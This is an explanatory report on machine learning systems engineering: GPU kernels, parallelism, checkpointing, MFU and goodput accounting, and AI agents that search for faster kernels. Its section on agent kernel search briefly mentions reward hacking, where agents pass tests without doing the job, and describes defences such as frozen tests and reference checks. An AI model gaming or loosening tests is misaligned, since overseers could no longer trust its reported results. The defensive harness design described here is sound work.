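# Automating machine learning systems engineering: kernels, distributed training and debugging

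## What is machine learning systems engineering, and what does it try to maximize?

Machine learning systems engineering is the work of making AI chips do useful calculation. It includes writing the small programs that run on each chip, splitting one model across thousands of chips, assigning jobs to machines, and repairing runs that stop or slow down. Engineers in this field usually take a model that someone else designed and try to train it, or serve it to users, while wasting as little chip time as possible.

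The chips are accelerators, built for parallel arithmetic: Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and a few rivals. Each pairs a very fast matrix multiplier with a stack of fast memory, but its rated speed is hard to reach in practice. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily run at a tenth of that speed if it spends too much time moving numbers around in memory.

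Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 23 billion of them are used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining, the first stage of training, used 23.8 trillion tokens of text and took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs. Such a run is a loop. In each step, the GPUs pass a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, work backwards to compute the gradients (how each parameter should change), and update the parameters.

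### From model code to kernels

Researchers usually write a model in Python, which is convenient and far too slow for the arithmetic itself. A compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip, bridges part of the gap. Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026), in *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, describe how the usual one works. It first turns the model into a graph of operations on arrays of numbers: matrix multiplications, sums, functions that act on one element at a time. It then merges some neighboring operations and maps what remains onto kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, across many threads of a GPU or other accelerator at once. (The core of an operating system has the same name and nothing to do with it.)

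The chip runs its kernels largely one after another, and each one writes its result to memory for the next to read back. Fusing two kernels removes that round trip. Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it, consists of two matrix multiplications with a step between them. FlashAttention, the best-known example of fusion, does all three in a single kernel. Compilers miss many other chances to fuse kernels. Dürrmeier and Lerner counted the kernels in one repeating block of three OpenAI models and found 13 in GPT-2, 17 in GPT-3 and 21 in the much newer GPT-OSS. The compiler left most of GPT-OSS's extra operations unfused.

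People write the important kernels by hand and collect them in libraries. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a library takes, unseen by its user, when a model calls for attention. The library checks the shape and number format of the inputs, looks up which kernel suits those inputs and that model of GPU, compiles a specialized version if none exists yet, and launches the kernel. Any of these steps can go wrong. Of the 300 bug reports that Gao and colleagues sorted by symptom, just over half concerned failures to install or build the software, before any kernel had run.

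A kernel that is fast on its own can also slow down the whole training run. Reflection AI found that its kernel for normalization, which rescales numbers between layers, took up so many of the GPU's processor blocks that the kernels handling communication between chips had to wait. Switching to an implementation that was faster and used fewer processor blocks cut the time of every training step by 10 percent.

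### Splitting the model over chips

No single accelerator can hold a large model during training. Its memory would have to fit the parameters, their gradients, and the running statistics that the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) keeps for each parameter. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), engineers at Samsung SDS, put the total at about 16 bytes per parameter in *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, their account of further training an existing model. Their model, a fifteenth the size of Beam, had 32.76 billion parameters and therefore needed 525 gigabytes, while each chip had 275 gigabytes.

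Engineers divide the work in three common ways. Data parallelism splits the batch, so every chip runs the same model on different text, and the chips add up their gradients at the end of the step. In its plain form, every chip keeps a full copy of the model, so it doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs for the model. A refinement, fully sharded data parallelism, has each chip store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the other slices just before it needs them. Kim and colleagues used it to cut the 525 gigabytes to about 33 on each of their 16 chips.

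Tensor parallelism splits the model within a layer, so that each chip holds part of every large matrix and computes part of every product. According to the chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in the Google DeepMind textbook, sharded data parallelism moves parameters between chips, while tensor parallelism moves activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. A chip can fetch parameters ahead of time while it does other work, but it needs the activations before it can start the next multiplication. Slow communication therefore delays tensor parallelism more, so engineers try to run it over the fastest links they have.

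Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. The first chip computes the first few layers and sends its activations to the second chip, which computes the next few, and so on. Little data passes between chips, so the method suits slower networks. But the first chip sits idle while the last ones work, unless engineers split the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another.

Large runs mix these methods, and the connections between chips constrain the mix. Beam's GPUs are in racks of 72, and the links inside a rack carry well over ten times as much data per chip as the network between racks. Reflection AI therefore kept the chips in one rack whenever it split a layer across them. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. This adds another kind of split, with different experts on different chips.

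All of these schemes depend on collective communication, in which every chip in a group must take part in an exchange of data before any can go on. Data parallelism uses an all-reduce, which sums the gradients of all chips and gives each chip the total. An all-reduce has two steps, which the sharded version uses separately. A reduce-scatter gives each chip one slice of the sum, and an all-gather gives every chip all the slices. Mixture-of-experts models also need an all-to-all, in which each chip sends a different message to every other chip. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one all-to-all sends tokens to their experts and another returns the results.

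These operations are fragile because every chip must take part. In the Samsung SDS run, one of the 16 chips had up to 0.17 percent less text than the others. It ran out of data first, left the training loop and entered the all-reduce that guards model saving. The other fifteen were still exchanging gradients in a reduce-scatter. Each side waited for the other, and the run hung for three hours without an error message. Kim and colleagues point out that a short test run could not have caught this, since it stops before any chip reaches the end of its data.

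### Schedulers and checkpoints

A run can't start until the scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's machines to waiting jobs, gives it chips. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own TPUs, compares the task to packing boxes of different sizes into a truck whose contents keep changing. A training job needs all its chips at once, often in a particular arrangement, so it may not fit even when the cluster has plenty of free chips. The scheduler may then have to move or interrupt smaller jobs to make room. Reflection AI's scheduler also kept some GPUs in reserve. Beam used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, and the other eight ran low-priority work until a failure made them necessary.

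Because every chip waits for every other, one broken chip can stop them all. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which training can resume. A checkpoint has to include the parameters, the optimizer's statistics, the position in the training data and the seeds of the random number generators. For Beam this came to 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a failure, but the copying can slow the run down. Reflection AI avoided much of this slowdown by copying the data out while the next steps were running.

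### MFU, goodput and the misleading percentage

Engineers use two main numbers to judge a run. The first, goodput, is the share of the run's wall-clock time spent on training steps that are kept in the final result. Time spent noticing a failure, restarting, loading a checkpoint and redoing lost steps lowers goodput. Beam's pretraining had a goodput of 77 percent.

The second is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of the kind that chips do in bulk.) It is the arithmetic the model needs per second of training, divided by the peak arithmetic rate of the chips. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, write it as

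MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so it needs about 140 billion operations per token. Each of its GPUs has a peak rate of 2,250 trillion operations per second, and the run's MFU in steady operation was 21 percent, so each GPU processed about 3,400 tokens per second. An MFU this far below 100 percent does not mean the run is broken, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other.

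Neither number is the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines that figure as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels was executing, so a kernel counts however little of the chip it uses. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, note that a job running on one of the 108 processor blocks of an NVIDIA A100 can show as 100 percent. They measured the blocks directly on a Princeton research cluster of 319 GPUs in the fall of 2024 and found 29 percent of computing capacity in use, while the median job that requested several GPUs waited two days in the queue. That cluster served mostly chemists and engineers with small jobs, so the 29 percent is a poor guide to an AI company's fleet, but the utilization metric has the same flaw on any fleet.

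Enskat and Wiesner saw the same thing in model training. They ran small language models on six types of GPU, varying the batch size, the number of text sequences a chip handles at once. MFU was around 1 percent with one sequence and between 28 and 44 percent with 128, depending on the chip. AMD's MI210 showed 100 percent utilization at every batch size from 1 to 128. The hung run at Samsung SDS did no training for three hours, yet its utilization still read 100 percent. A drop in power draw, from about 1,000 watts per GPU to about 190, revealed the hang.

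A wasteful model design can still score well on MFU, because MFU counts all the arithmetic that the design calls for.

### The accounting identity

Put together, these measures account for everything between the chips an organization owns and the calculation it gets from them:

useful arithmetic = peak rate × share of chips assigned to jobs × goodput × MFU

The share assigned, goodput and MFU can be multiplied together because their terms cancel. The share assigned is assigned chip-hours divided by all chip-hours. Goodput is the chip-hours spent on retained steps divided by assigned chip-hours. MFU is the arithmetic done in those retained steps divided by what the chips could have done in them at full speed. Wongpanich and colleagues use a similar product at Google, with three factors they call scheduling, runtime and program goodput.

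For example, suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the fleet's peak is 10<sup>19</sup>. The company keeps 90 percent of them assigned, with a goodput of 80 percent and an MFU of 40 percent. The fleet then delivers 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 of its peak, or 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a second. Raising MFU from 40 to 50 percent would increase useful output by a quarter, as much as buying 2,500 more chips and running them equally well. Perfect scheduling would add only 11 percent, because 90 percent of the chips are already assigned.

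Beam's published figures allow a rough check of the identity on a real run, leaving out the share of chips assigned. The check uses an MFU of 18 percent rather than the steady 21 percent, because Beam ran slowly for a while after each restart and Reflection AI counts that slowness in MFU. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.77 gives about 14 percent of peak. The token count gives the same result: 23.8 trillion tokens at 140 billion operations each make 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and at peak the 6,144 chips could have done 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 20.2 days, the length of the run without the 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work. Over the full 21.9 days, the result is nearer 13 percent.

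Only money and chip supply can raise the peak rate. Engineering can raise the other three factors. Better kernels and better splits raise MFU, quicker recovery raises goodput, and better scheduling raises the share assigned. This work has always needed skilled people, and there are never enough of them. Austin and colleagues write that promising model designs routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody puts in the effort to make them do so. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Which of these factors can cheap engineering labor raise, and by how much? Would the extra arithmetic speed up AI research, or does computing power limit research so tightly that better use of the same chips would make little difference?

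## Why does a healthy training run use only part of its chips' speed?

A training run can go for days without a fault and still use only a fraction of its chips' rated speed. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that training on a group of large clusters inside Nvidia averaged about 20 percent of that speed, a measure called MFU, over two weeks. They consider 35 to 50 percent healthy, so even a healthy run loses at least half of the peak. The hardware causes some of that loss, and the rest comes from how the model and its program use the hardware.

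### The roofline model

Two speeds limit any single kernel: how fast the chip can calculate, and how fast it can move numbers to and from its memory. The roofline model combines them:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move each second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a kernel does for each byte it moves. On a graph, the limit on a kernel's speed rises with operations per byte and then goes flat, like a roof. This limit is a simple version of the speed-of-light bound, which is the shortest time that given hardware could take to do a calculation.

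Beam's chip, Nvidia's GB300, can do at most 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory can move about 8 trillion bytes a second, which is about 281 operations per byte. A kernel that does fewer operations than that per byte it moves to or from memory leaves some of the arithmetic units idle, however well it's written.

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations, because each of the 67 million numbers in the result needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The kernel reads two matrices and writes one, at two bytes per number, so it moves 403 million bytes. That is about 2,700 operations per byte, far above the threshold of 281, so arithmetic speed sets the limit and the kernel takes at least 0.49 milliseconds.

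Adding the same two matrices moves the same 403 million bytes but takes only 67 million additions, one for every six bytes. A language model does this in every layer when it adds the layer's output to its input. The roofline for this addition is 1.3 trillion operations a second, or 0.06 percent of the peak, so the kernel needs 0.05 milliseconds. That is a tenth of the multiplication's time for one sixteen-thousandth of its arithmetic. Three such steps after each multiplication would lower the MFU of the whole sequence to 76 percent, even with perfect kernels. Fusing them into the multiplication avoids much of that loss.

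Even a matrix multiplication on its own falls short of the chip's rated peak. The chip's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and the kernel pads a matrix with zeros when it does not divide evenly into blocks. Pedersen and colleagues measured this waste at 2 to 3 percent on average for large, well-aligned matrices, and at more than 50 percent for some small ones. The rated peak also assumes the chip's top clock speed, and the chip slows its clock when it gets hot or draws too much power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a report on training language models with filtered data, gives two peaks for Nvidia's older H100 chip: 989 trillion operations a second in the specification, and 794.5 trillion, about a fifth less, that a matrix multiplication can reach. The project's training runs ran at 558 trillion, which is 56 percent of the specified peak and 70 percent of the achievable one.

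### Waiting for other chips

The same reasoning applies to the network. A GPU in Beam's cluster can receive about 50 billion bytes a second from another rack, compared with 8 trillion from its own memory. The chip could do 45,000 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive from another rack. Engineers therefore try to give each chip something to calculate while it waits for data.

This is hardest for mixture-of-experts models, in which tokens travel to their experts and back in every expert layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by Nvidia, estimates that before any optimization this traffic takes about 20 percent of training time when fast links connect the chips, and 40 to 60 percent when it has to cross a slower network. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, Nvidia's engineers wrote faster exchange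 kernels and then overlapped the exchanges of one piece of the batch with the arithmetic of another. The overlap cut the waiting from 30–40 percent of each step to under 5 percent. But the kernels that move data need processor blocks too, and reserving 20 of them made matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI also found that overlapping can add more time to the arithmetic than it saves in waiting.

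Adding chips to a fixed amount of work makes each chip spend a larger share of its time waiting, because it has less to calculate between exchanges. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that when ByteDance trained a model with 352 billion parameters, MFU fell from 32.5 to 27.9 percent as engineers added GPUs and kept the batch the same size.

Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle at the start and end of every step. *MoFa* (2025), a cost model for pretraining, treats these phases as a warm-up and a cool-down. In the simplest schedule, with eight groups of chips and a batch cut into 32 pieces, each group works during 32 of every 39 time slots, or 82 percent. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces raises this to 90 percent, but makes the matrix multiplications smaller and less efficient.

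Chips also wait when the load is uneven, because those holding less popular experts get fewer tokens than the others. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BaGuaLu-2* that the imbalance stayed below 1.2 times in 97 percent of training steps but reached up to 2.6 times in the rest. The spikes mattered mostly because they filled up the chips' memory. On 512 GPUs, settings sized for the average step reached an MFU of 30.0 percent, but the run crashed on the spikes, and each restart took as long as 16 normal steps. Settings with room for the worst case never crashed but reached only 24.6 percent. Their solution was software that decides, for each piece of the batch, which activations to keep in memory, move out or recompute later. It trained 13 to 14 percent faster on average than two existing systems. Better balancing could not have removed the spikes, because it corrects for the load in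 past steps, and the spikes come from the text in the current one.

Sometimes one chip is slower than the rest. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs at Tencent that lost about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7 percent of its computing time, to slowdowns that raised no error. The causes of slowdowns across the cluster included weak chips, degraded network links and pauses to compile kernels in the middle of training. Ordinary software can also cause slowdowns. Python occasionally pauses to clean up unused memory, and if machines pause at different moments, every pause delays the whole run. Reflection AI turned off the automatic cleanup and instead ran it on all machines together every 50 steps.

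### Many small kernels

A CPU launches the GPU's kernels, and each launch takes several microseconds. When a kernel runs for half a millisecond, launching doesn't delay the GPU, because the next kernel is ready long before the GPU needs it. When kernels last only a few microseconds, the GPU finishes each one and sits idle until the CPU launches the next.

Mixture-of-experts models need many such kernels to choose experts, sort the tokens and put the results back in order. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the running time of Llama 3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), and less than 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and routing tokens still took about 9 percent of each layer's time after the engineers had optimized these steps. One remedy is to record a sequence of kernel launches and replay it with a single command,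 which made DeepSeek-V3 training 10 percent faster but used about 7 gigabytes of extra memory. The recording needs fixed matrix sizes, but the number of tokens per expert changes at every step, so the engineers had to redesign the expert kernels before they could record those too.

Low-precision arithmetic also adds small kernels. Nvidia's current chips have a peak speed about four times higher for 4-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones, but the program has to rescale and repack the numbers before each multiplication. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and got 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's own 4-bit library reached 27,600. Hu then fused the conversion steps with the multiplications and reached 37,900, which is 37 percent faster than Nvidia's library on the same chips. The faster training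 reduced quality somewhat. One recipe that ran almost as fast ended with a training loss 2.1 percent above that of the 16-bit run.

### What large runs achieve

Huawei has published figures for a dense model (*Pangu Ultra*, 2025) and a mixture of experts (*Pangu Ultra MoE*, 2025), both trained on its own Ascend chips. The table lists these figures with those from the other large runs.

| Source | Model | Chips | MFU |
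|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | Dense | Huawei Ascend | over 52% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Mixture of experts, 718 billion parameters | about 6,000 Huawei Ascend | 30% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 1,040 billion | 12,288 GPUs | 35% |
| *MegaScale-MoE* | Mixture of experts, 352 billion | GPUs, number varied | 28–32% |
| Reflection AI | Mixture of experts, 501 billion | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 | 21% (18% with restarts) |

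Older reports give higher percentages. In *MegaScale* (2024), for example, ByteDance reached 55.2 percent with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Part of the decline comes from the switch to mixtures of experts, and part may come from faster chips, which are harder to keep busy. The figures of Zhai and colleagues imply a peak of roughly 500 trillion operations a second per GPU, less than a quarter of the GB300's.

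MFU figures also depend on which peak speed is used and how the model's operations are counted. Tao and colleagues got 858 trillion useful operations a second from each GPU while training a 1.2-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 38 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak and 19 percent of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54 percent, one of the best in the fleet. The training software had miscounted the model's arithmetic, and the chips' own counters showed 26 percent.

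The roofline explains much of the gap between dense models and mixtures of experts. To run an expert, the chip must read the expert's whole weight matrix from memory, however few tokens it processes. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so each expert gets only about 128 tokens at a time. With a matrix of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, the chip does about 118 operations per byte, and at that ratio the roofline on a GB300 is 42 percent of the peak. The kernel would need about 340 tokens per expert to reach the flat part of the roofline. DeepSeek-V3 also has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so engineers must spread it over many chips just to store it, and each chip then has little arithmetic to do between data exchanges.

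Mixture-of-experts models can be worth training despite a low MFU, because they need far less arithmetic than a dense model of the same quality. But a model that saves arithmetic does not always save chip time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts designs on 64 GPUs. One with fewer active parameters led for most of training when progress was measured by arithmetic done, but the result changed when that arithmetic was divided by each run's MFU to get the chip time used.

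### Long contexts and reinforcement learning

MFU usually falls further after pretraining. Reflection AI's next stage, which it calls midtraining, taught Beam to handle long texts. The median MFU in that stage was 13.7 percent with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with 512,000. Some of that drop may arise because Reflection AI leaves the arithmetic of attention out of its count. This omission made a difference of only 2 percent in pretraining but matters more as texts get longer.

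In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the chips generate answers. In a campaign on about 10,500 GPUs, Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate text for every GPU that trained. Each text is generated one token at a time, and the chip must read the active weights again for every token. With 16-bit weights, the chip does about one operation per byte read, multiplied by the number of texts it handles at once. By the roofline, a GB300 would have to generate at least 281 texts at once to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth, and it also needs enough memory to store the context of each one.

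The training chips can only train on finished answers, so they also lose time when the writers fall behind. To save memory, Reflection AI had them discard all activations and recompute them in the backward pass. MFU does not count this repeated work. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputation reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. Reflection AI published no MFU for its reinforcement learning.

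### Idle chips in research clusters

A run's MFU doesn't count chips that nobody is using. Researchers use chips in bursts, launching a set of experiments and then studying the results before launching more. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that this lowers utilization even at the largest AI companies. It also described an internal memo from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that put MFU at around 11 percent across about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival called that "appallingly low" but said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting past 40 percent. If the memo's figure includes idle chips, it reflects how xAI schedules its chips as well as how efficiently its code runs.

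xAI later handed over Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 accelerators, to its rival Anthropic. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the cluster had more capacity than the users of xAI's chatbot needed, and that its mix of chip types made it a poor place to train. (A run that mixes fast and slow chips moves at the pace of the slow ones.) Companies rarely publish the share of their research chips that sit idle. Even inside Nvidia, about 80 percent of GPU-hours had no MFU measurement at all when Pedersen and colleagues did their review.

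### What better code can change

Better software cannot overcome the limits set by a chip's clock speed or the bandwidth of its memory and links, but it can remove extra trips to memory, launch delays, badly timed communication and some of the wasted memory. Huawei raised the MFU of its dense model from 43 to over 52 percent, partly by fusing kernels. It raised the MFU of its mixture of experts from about 19 to 30 percent. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes moving Meta's recommendation models from Nvidia to AMD chips. Redesigning the models for the new chip and choosing better kernels made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with a direct port. Gains like these are largest where the starting point is poor.

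Other losses come from the model's design. No kernel can give an expert more tokens than the router sends it. Researchers could use fewer, larger experts or bigger batches, but that changes the model or how it learns, so they would have to check that quality doesn't drop.

How much a run can speed up depends on how efficient it already is. The dense runs in *Deep Ignorance* reached 70 percent of an H100's maximum speed, so they could run at most 1.4 times as fast. For mixture-of-experts models, a rough comparison is Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, which reached 857 trillion operations a second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic on 256 GB200 chips, about 34 percent of their peak. Beam reached 21 percent, which suggests it could run about 1.6 times as fast. That estimate is probably optimistic, because Nvidia forced an even spread of tokens over the experts and used a cluster one twenty-fourth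 the size of Beam's.

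## How does an AI agent write a faster kernel?

Rewriting a kernel takes rare skill and a lot of trial and error. AI agents now do much of the trial and error and often supply the skill. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. The program around the agent, called its harness, compiles, tests and times whatever the agent writes, and accepts or rejects it.

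### The loop, step by step

The agent starts from a reference, a slow but trusted version of the operation. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) requires a replacement to compile, give the same output as the reference, and run measurably faster.

*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the University of Michigan that works on complete models. It first runs an ordinary PyTorch model on example inputs and records each operation it can replace, along with the matrix shapes, number format, memory layout, inputs and outputs. It treats two calls to the same operation with different shapes as separate targets, because code that is fast for one shape may be slow for another.

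A language model then gets this record and a description of the GPU, and writes a candidate kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. The harness compiles and runs the kernel. If the code fails to compile, crashes or accesses memory illegally, the harness sends the error back to the model, which has a limited number of attempts to repair the code.

A candidate kernel that runs may still give wrong answers, so the harness runs it on the recorded inputs and checks that its output matches PyTorch's within a tolerance. Requiring exact equality would reject correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Brodsky and colleagues point out that a pass shows agreement only on the recorded inputs.

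Kernels are hard to time accurately because the same kernel takes a slightly different time on every run, and for small inputs much of the measured time goes to launching the kernel. Du and colleagues run each kernel a few times before they start the clock, average several measurements, discard outliers and replay recorded launches, which keeps the variation within 1 percent. A search needs that precision because it picks the best of many candidates. If timings had a standard deviation of 5 percent, the kernel with the best timing out of 50 equally fast ones would look about 11 percent faster than it is, and the search would then build on a kernel that was no faster than the others.

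An agent that only times a kernel can learn that it is slow but not why. Many harnesses therefore also run a profiler, a tool that reads performance counters inside the chip. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* starts every round by running Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, and diagnoses the kernel from its readings before changing any code. If the memory link is full while the arithmetic units are idle, the kernel is on the sloping part of the roofline, and the agent should reduce memory traffic. If both are idle, the threads are probably waiting for one another.

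The agent then revises the kernel and repeats the loop. At the end, Kernel Forge puts the new kernel into the model only if it is correct and faster on the recorded inputs. Otherwise, the model keeps PyTorch's version.

Feedback from compiling and testing makes a large difference. In *MaxKernel*, a Google study by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 versions of each of 50 TPU kernels without feedback. For 40 of the kernels, no version worked. When the same model could compile, test and revise its code over five rounds, a typical run produced correct versions of 48 kernels.

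Kernels suit this loop better than most engineering work. The agent can check a kernel's output against the reference, and it has a single number to lower, the running time. A kernel is short enough for a model to read whole, and it runs quickly. The attention kernels in Wang and colleagues' tests each took between 7 and 33 milliseconds before optimization. A failed attempt wastes little time and damages nothing. By contrast, a team that changes a model's design has to train the new model before it knows whether the change helped.

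But an agent may find ways to pass a test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Databricks, a data and AI company, came to see validation as the foundation for the rest of the work, after first thinking that the search was the hard part. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* describes the company's harness, Proteus, which checks each kernel against a reference that Databricks controls. The resulting kernels for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

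### Ways to organize the search

In the simplest search, the agent repeatedly refines one kernel. Every version inherits the early choices, so the agent can end up refining a poor design. Wang and colleagues ran the same refinement agent five times on their 50 kernels. The average speedup ranged from 1.19 to 1.42, so the result of a single run depends a good deal on luck.

Several recent systems evolve a pool of programs to get past poor early choices, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Kernel-Smith does this with an adapted open-source program, on the model of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent. In each round, the harness shows the language model the reference and some kernels from the pool, including the fastest so far and others chosen because they are different. The model writes a new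 kernel, and the harness tests it and stores it by complexity and score. The error logs of failed kernels go into the next round so the model can learn from them. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) describes a variant with a library of lessons from earlier rounds and several separate pools, which keep one early success from taking over the search.

Evolution of this kind wastes many attempts. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four such systems. The winning program was typically only four to six revisions away from the starting one, and most rounds went into dead-end branches. About 30 percent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was to adjust a numerical constant, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.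 The tasks were mathematics and competitive programming, so kernel searches may behave differently. The waste is probably tolerable in kernel searches, since testing a failed kernel takes little compute.

Kernel Forge uses tree search. It keeps every correct kernel in a tree, in which the children of a kernel are revisions of it. Early in the search, a kernel that the harness has visited *n* times may have roughly √*n* children, so the harness branches out more from the places it returns to. When a kernel has its full number of children, the harness moves down to the child with the lowest score:

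score = L − C × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here L is the shortest running time found anywhere in the child's branch, N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the child, and C is a constant, which Brodsky and colleagues set to 1. The second term favors branches that the search has rarely visited. Suppose the parent has 20 visits. The fastest kernel in one branch takes 2.0 milliseconds, and the branch has 16 visits. The fastest kernel in the other takes 2.5 milliseconds, and the branch has 3 visits. The harness tries the second branch next because its score is 1.50, which is lower than the first branch's 1.57.

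This allows for improvements that take several steps, the first of which makes the kernel slower. But because the bonus uses a fixed constant, it would outweigh any difference between kernels that run in 0.05 milliseconds and hardly matter for kernels that take 50 milliseconds, unless the harness rescales the times first.

With 50 rounds per kernel, Kernel Forge beat PyTorch on 14 kernels in four models. The largest speedup in each model ranged from 1.52 times, for a pooling operation in an image model, to 2.83 times, for softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. None of these four speedups was for matrix multiplication, which takes most of a dense language model's running time. If softmax took 5 percent of a model's running time, the 2.83-fold speedup would make the whole model only about 3 percent faster.

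### Training a model to revise kernels

A team can also train the language model that writes the revisions. Expert-written kernels are scarce, so Du and colleagues made their own training examples. They collected 59,000 pieces of PyTorch code from public repositories and had a strong open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, run the evolutionary search on them. They first trained their model on the kernels from these searches that were both correct and fast, then used reinforcement learning on the single revisions that had gained the most speed. They did not train on full search histories because the model would have learned to repeat the many detours in them.

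The largest version, with 235 billion parameters, got the best average speedup on KernelBench, a standard set of kernel tasks, beating Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus in the same evolutionary search. A 30-billion-parameter version, trained for chips from the Chinese company MetaX, beat general models many times its size at writing kernels for those chips. Public code for MetaX chips is presumably much rarer than CUDA code, which would make special training more valuable for them. The same workflow has produced kernels for two widely used serving programs, SGLang and LMDeploy.

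### MaxKernel, Google's agents for TPUs

MaxKernel writes kernels in Pallas, which *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) describes as an extension of JAX, Google's numerical library for Python. Pallas gives the programmer direct control of memory and calculation, so whoever writes a kernel has to decide which blocks of a matrix to copy from the TPU's main memory into the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units, and when to copy them. A poor choice leaves those units idle.

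MaxKernel divides the job among several agents. Before any optimization begins, one of them writes tests from the reference code, and the harness freezes the tests so that the agents that write kernels cannot loosen them. A planning agent proposes a strategy, and other agents turn it into Pallas code and repair compilation errors. An autotuning agent systematically tries block sizes and similar settings. A profiling agent looks for the bottleneck, and its findings go into the next plan. If a kernel fails its tests, the harness drops it and returns to planning. After the last round, the harness takes the fastest correct version, even if it came from an early round.

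The agents can look up technical documentation, but Wang and colleagues excluded hand-written kernels from it to see what the agents could discover without copying. A developer can run MaxKernel one agent at a time and correct each plan or draft before the next agent starts.

The 50 test kernels come from *JAXBench* (Janapa Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen are operations from real language models and similar systems, and the others are short sequences of simpler operations. Wang and colleagues measured speedups against XLA, Google's standard compiler, and counted any slowdown as a speedup of 1.

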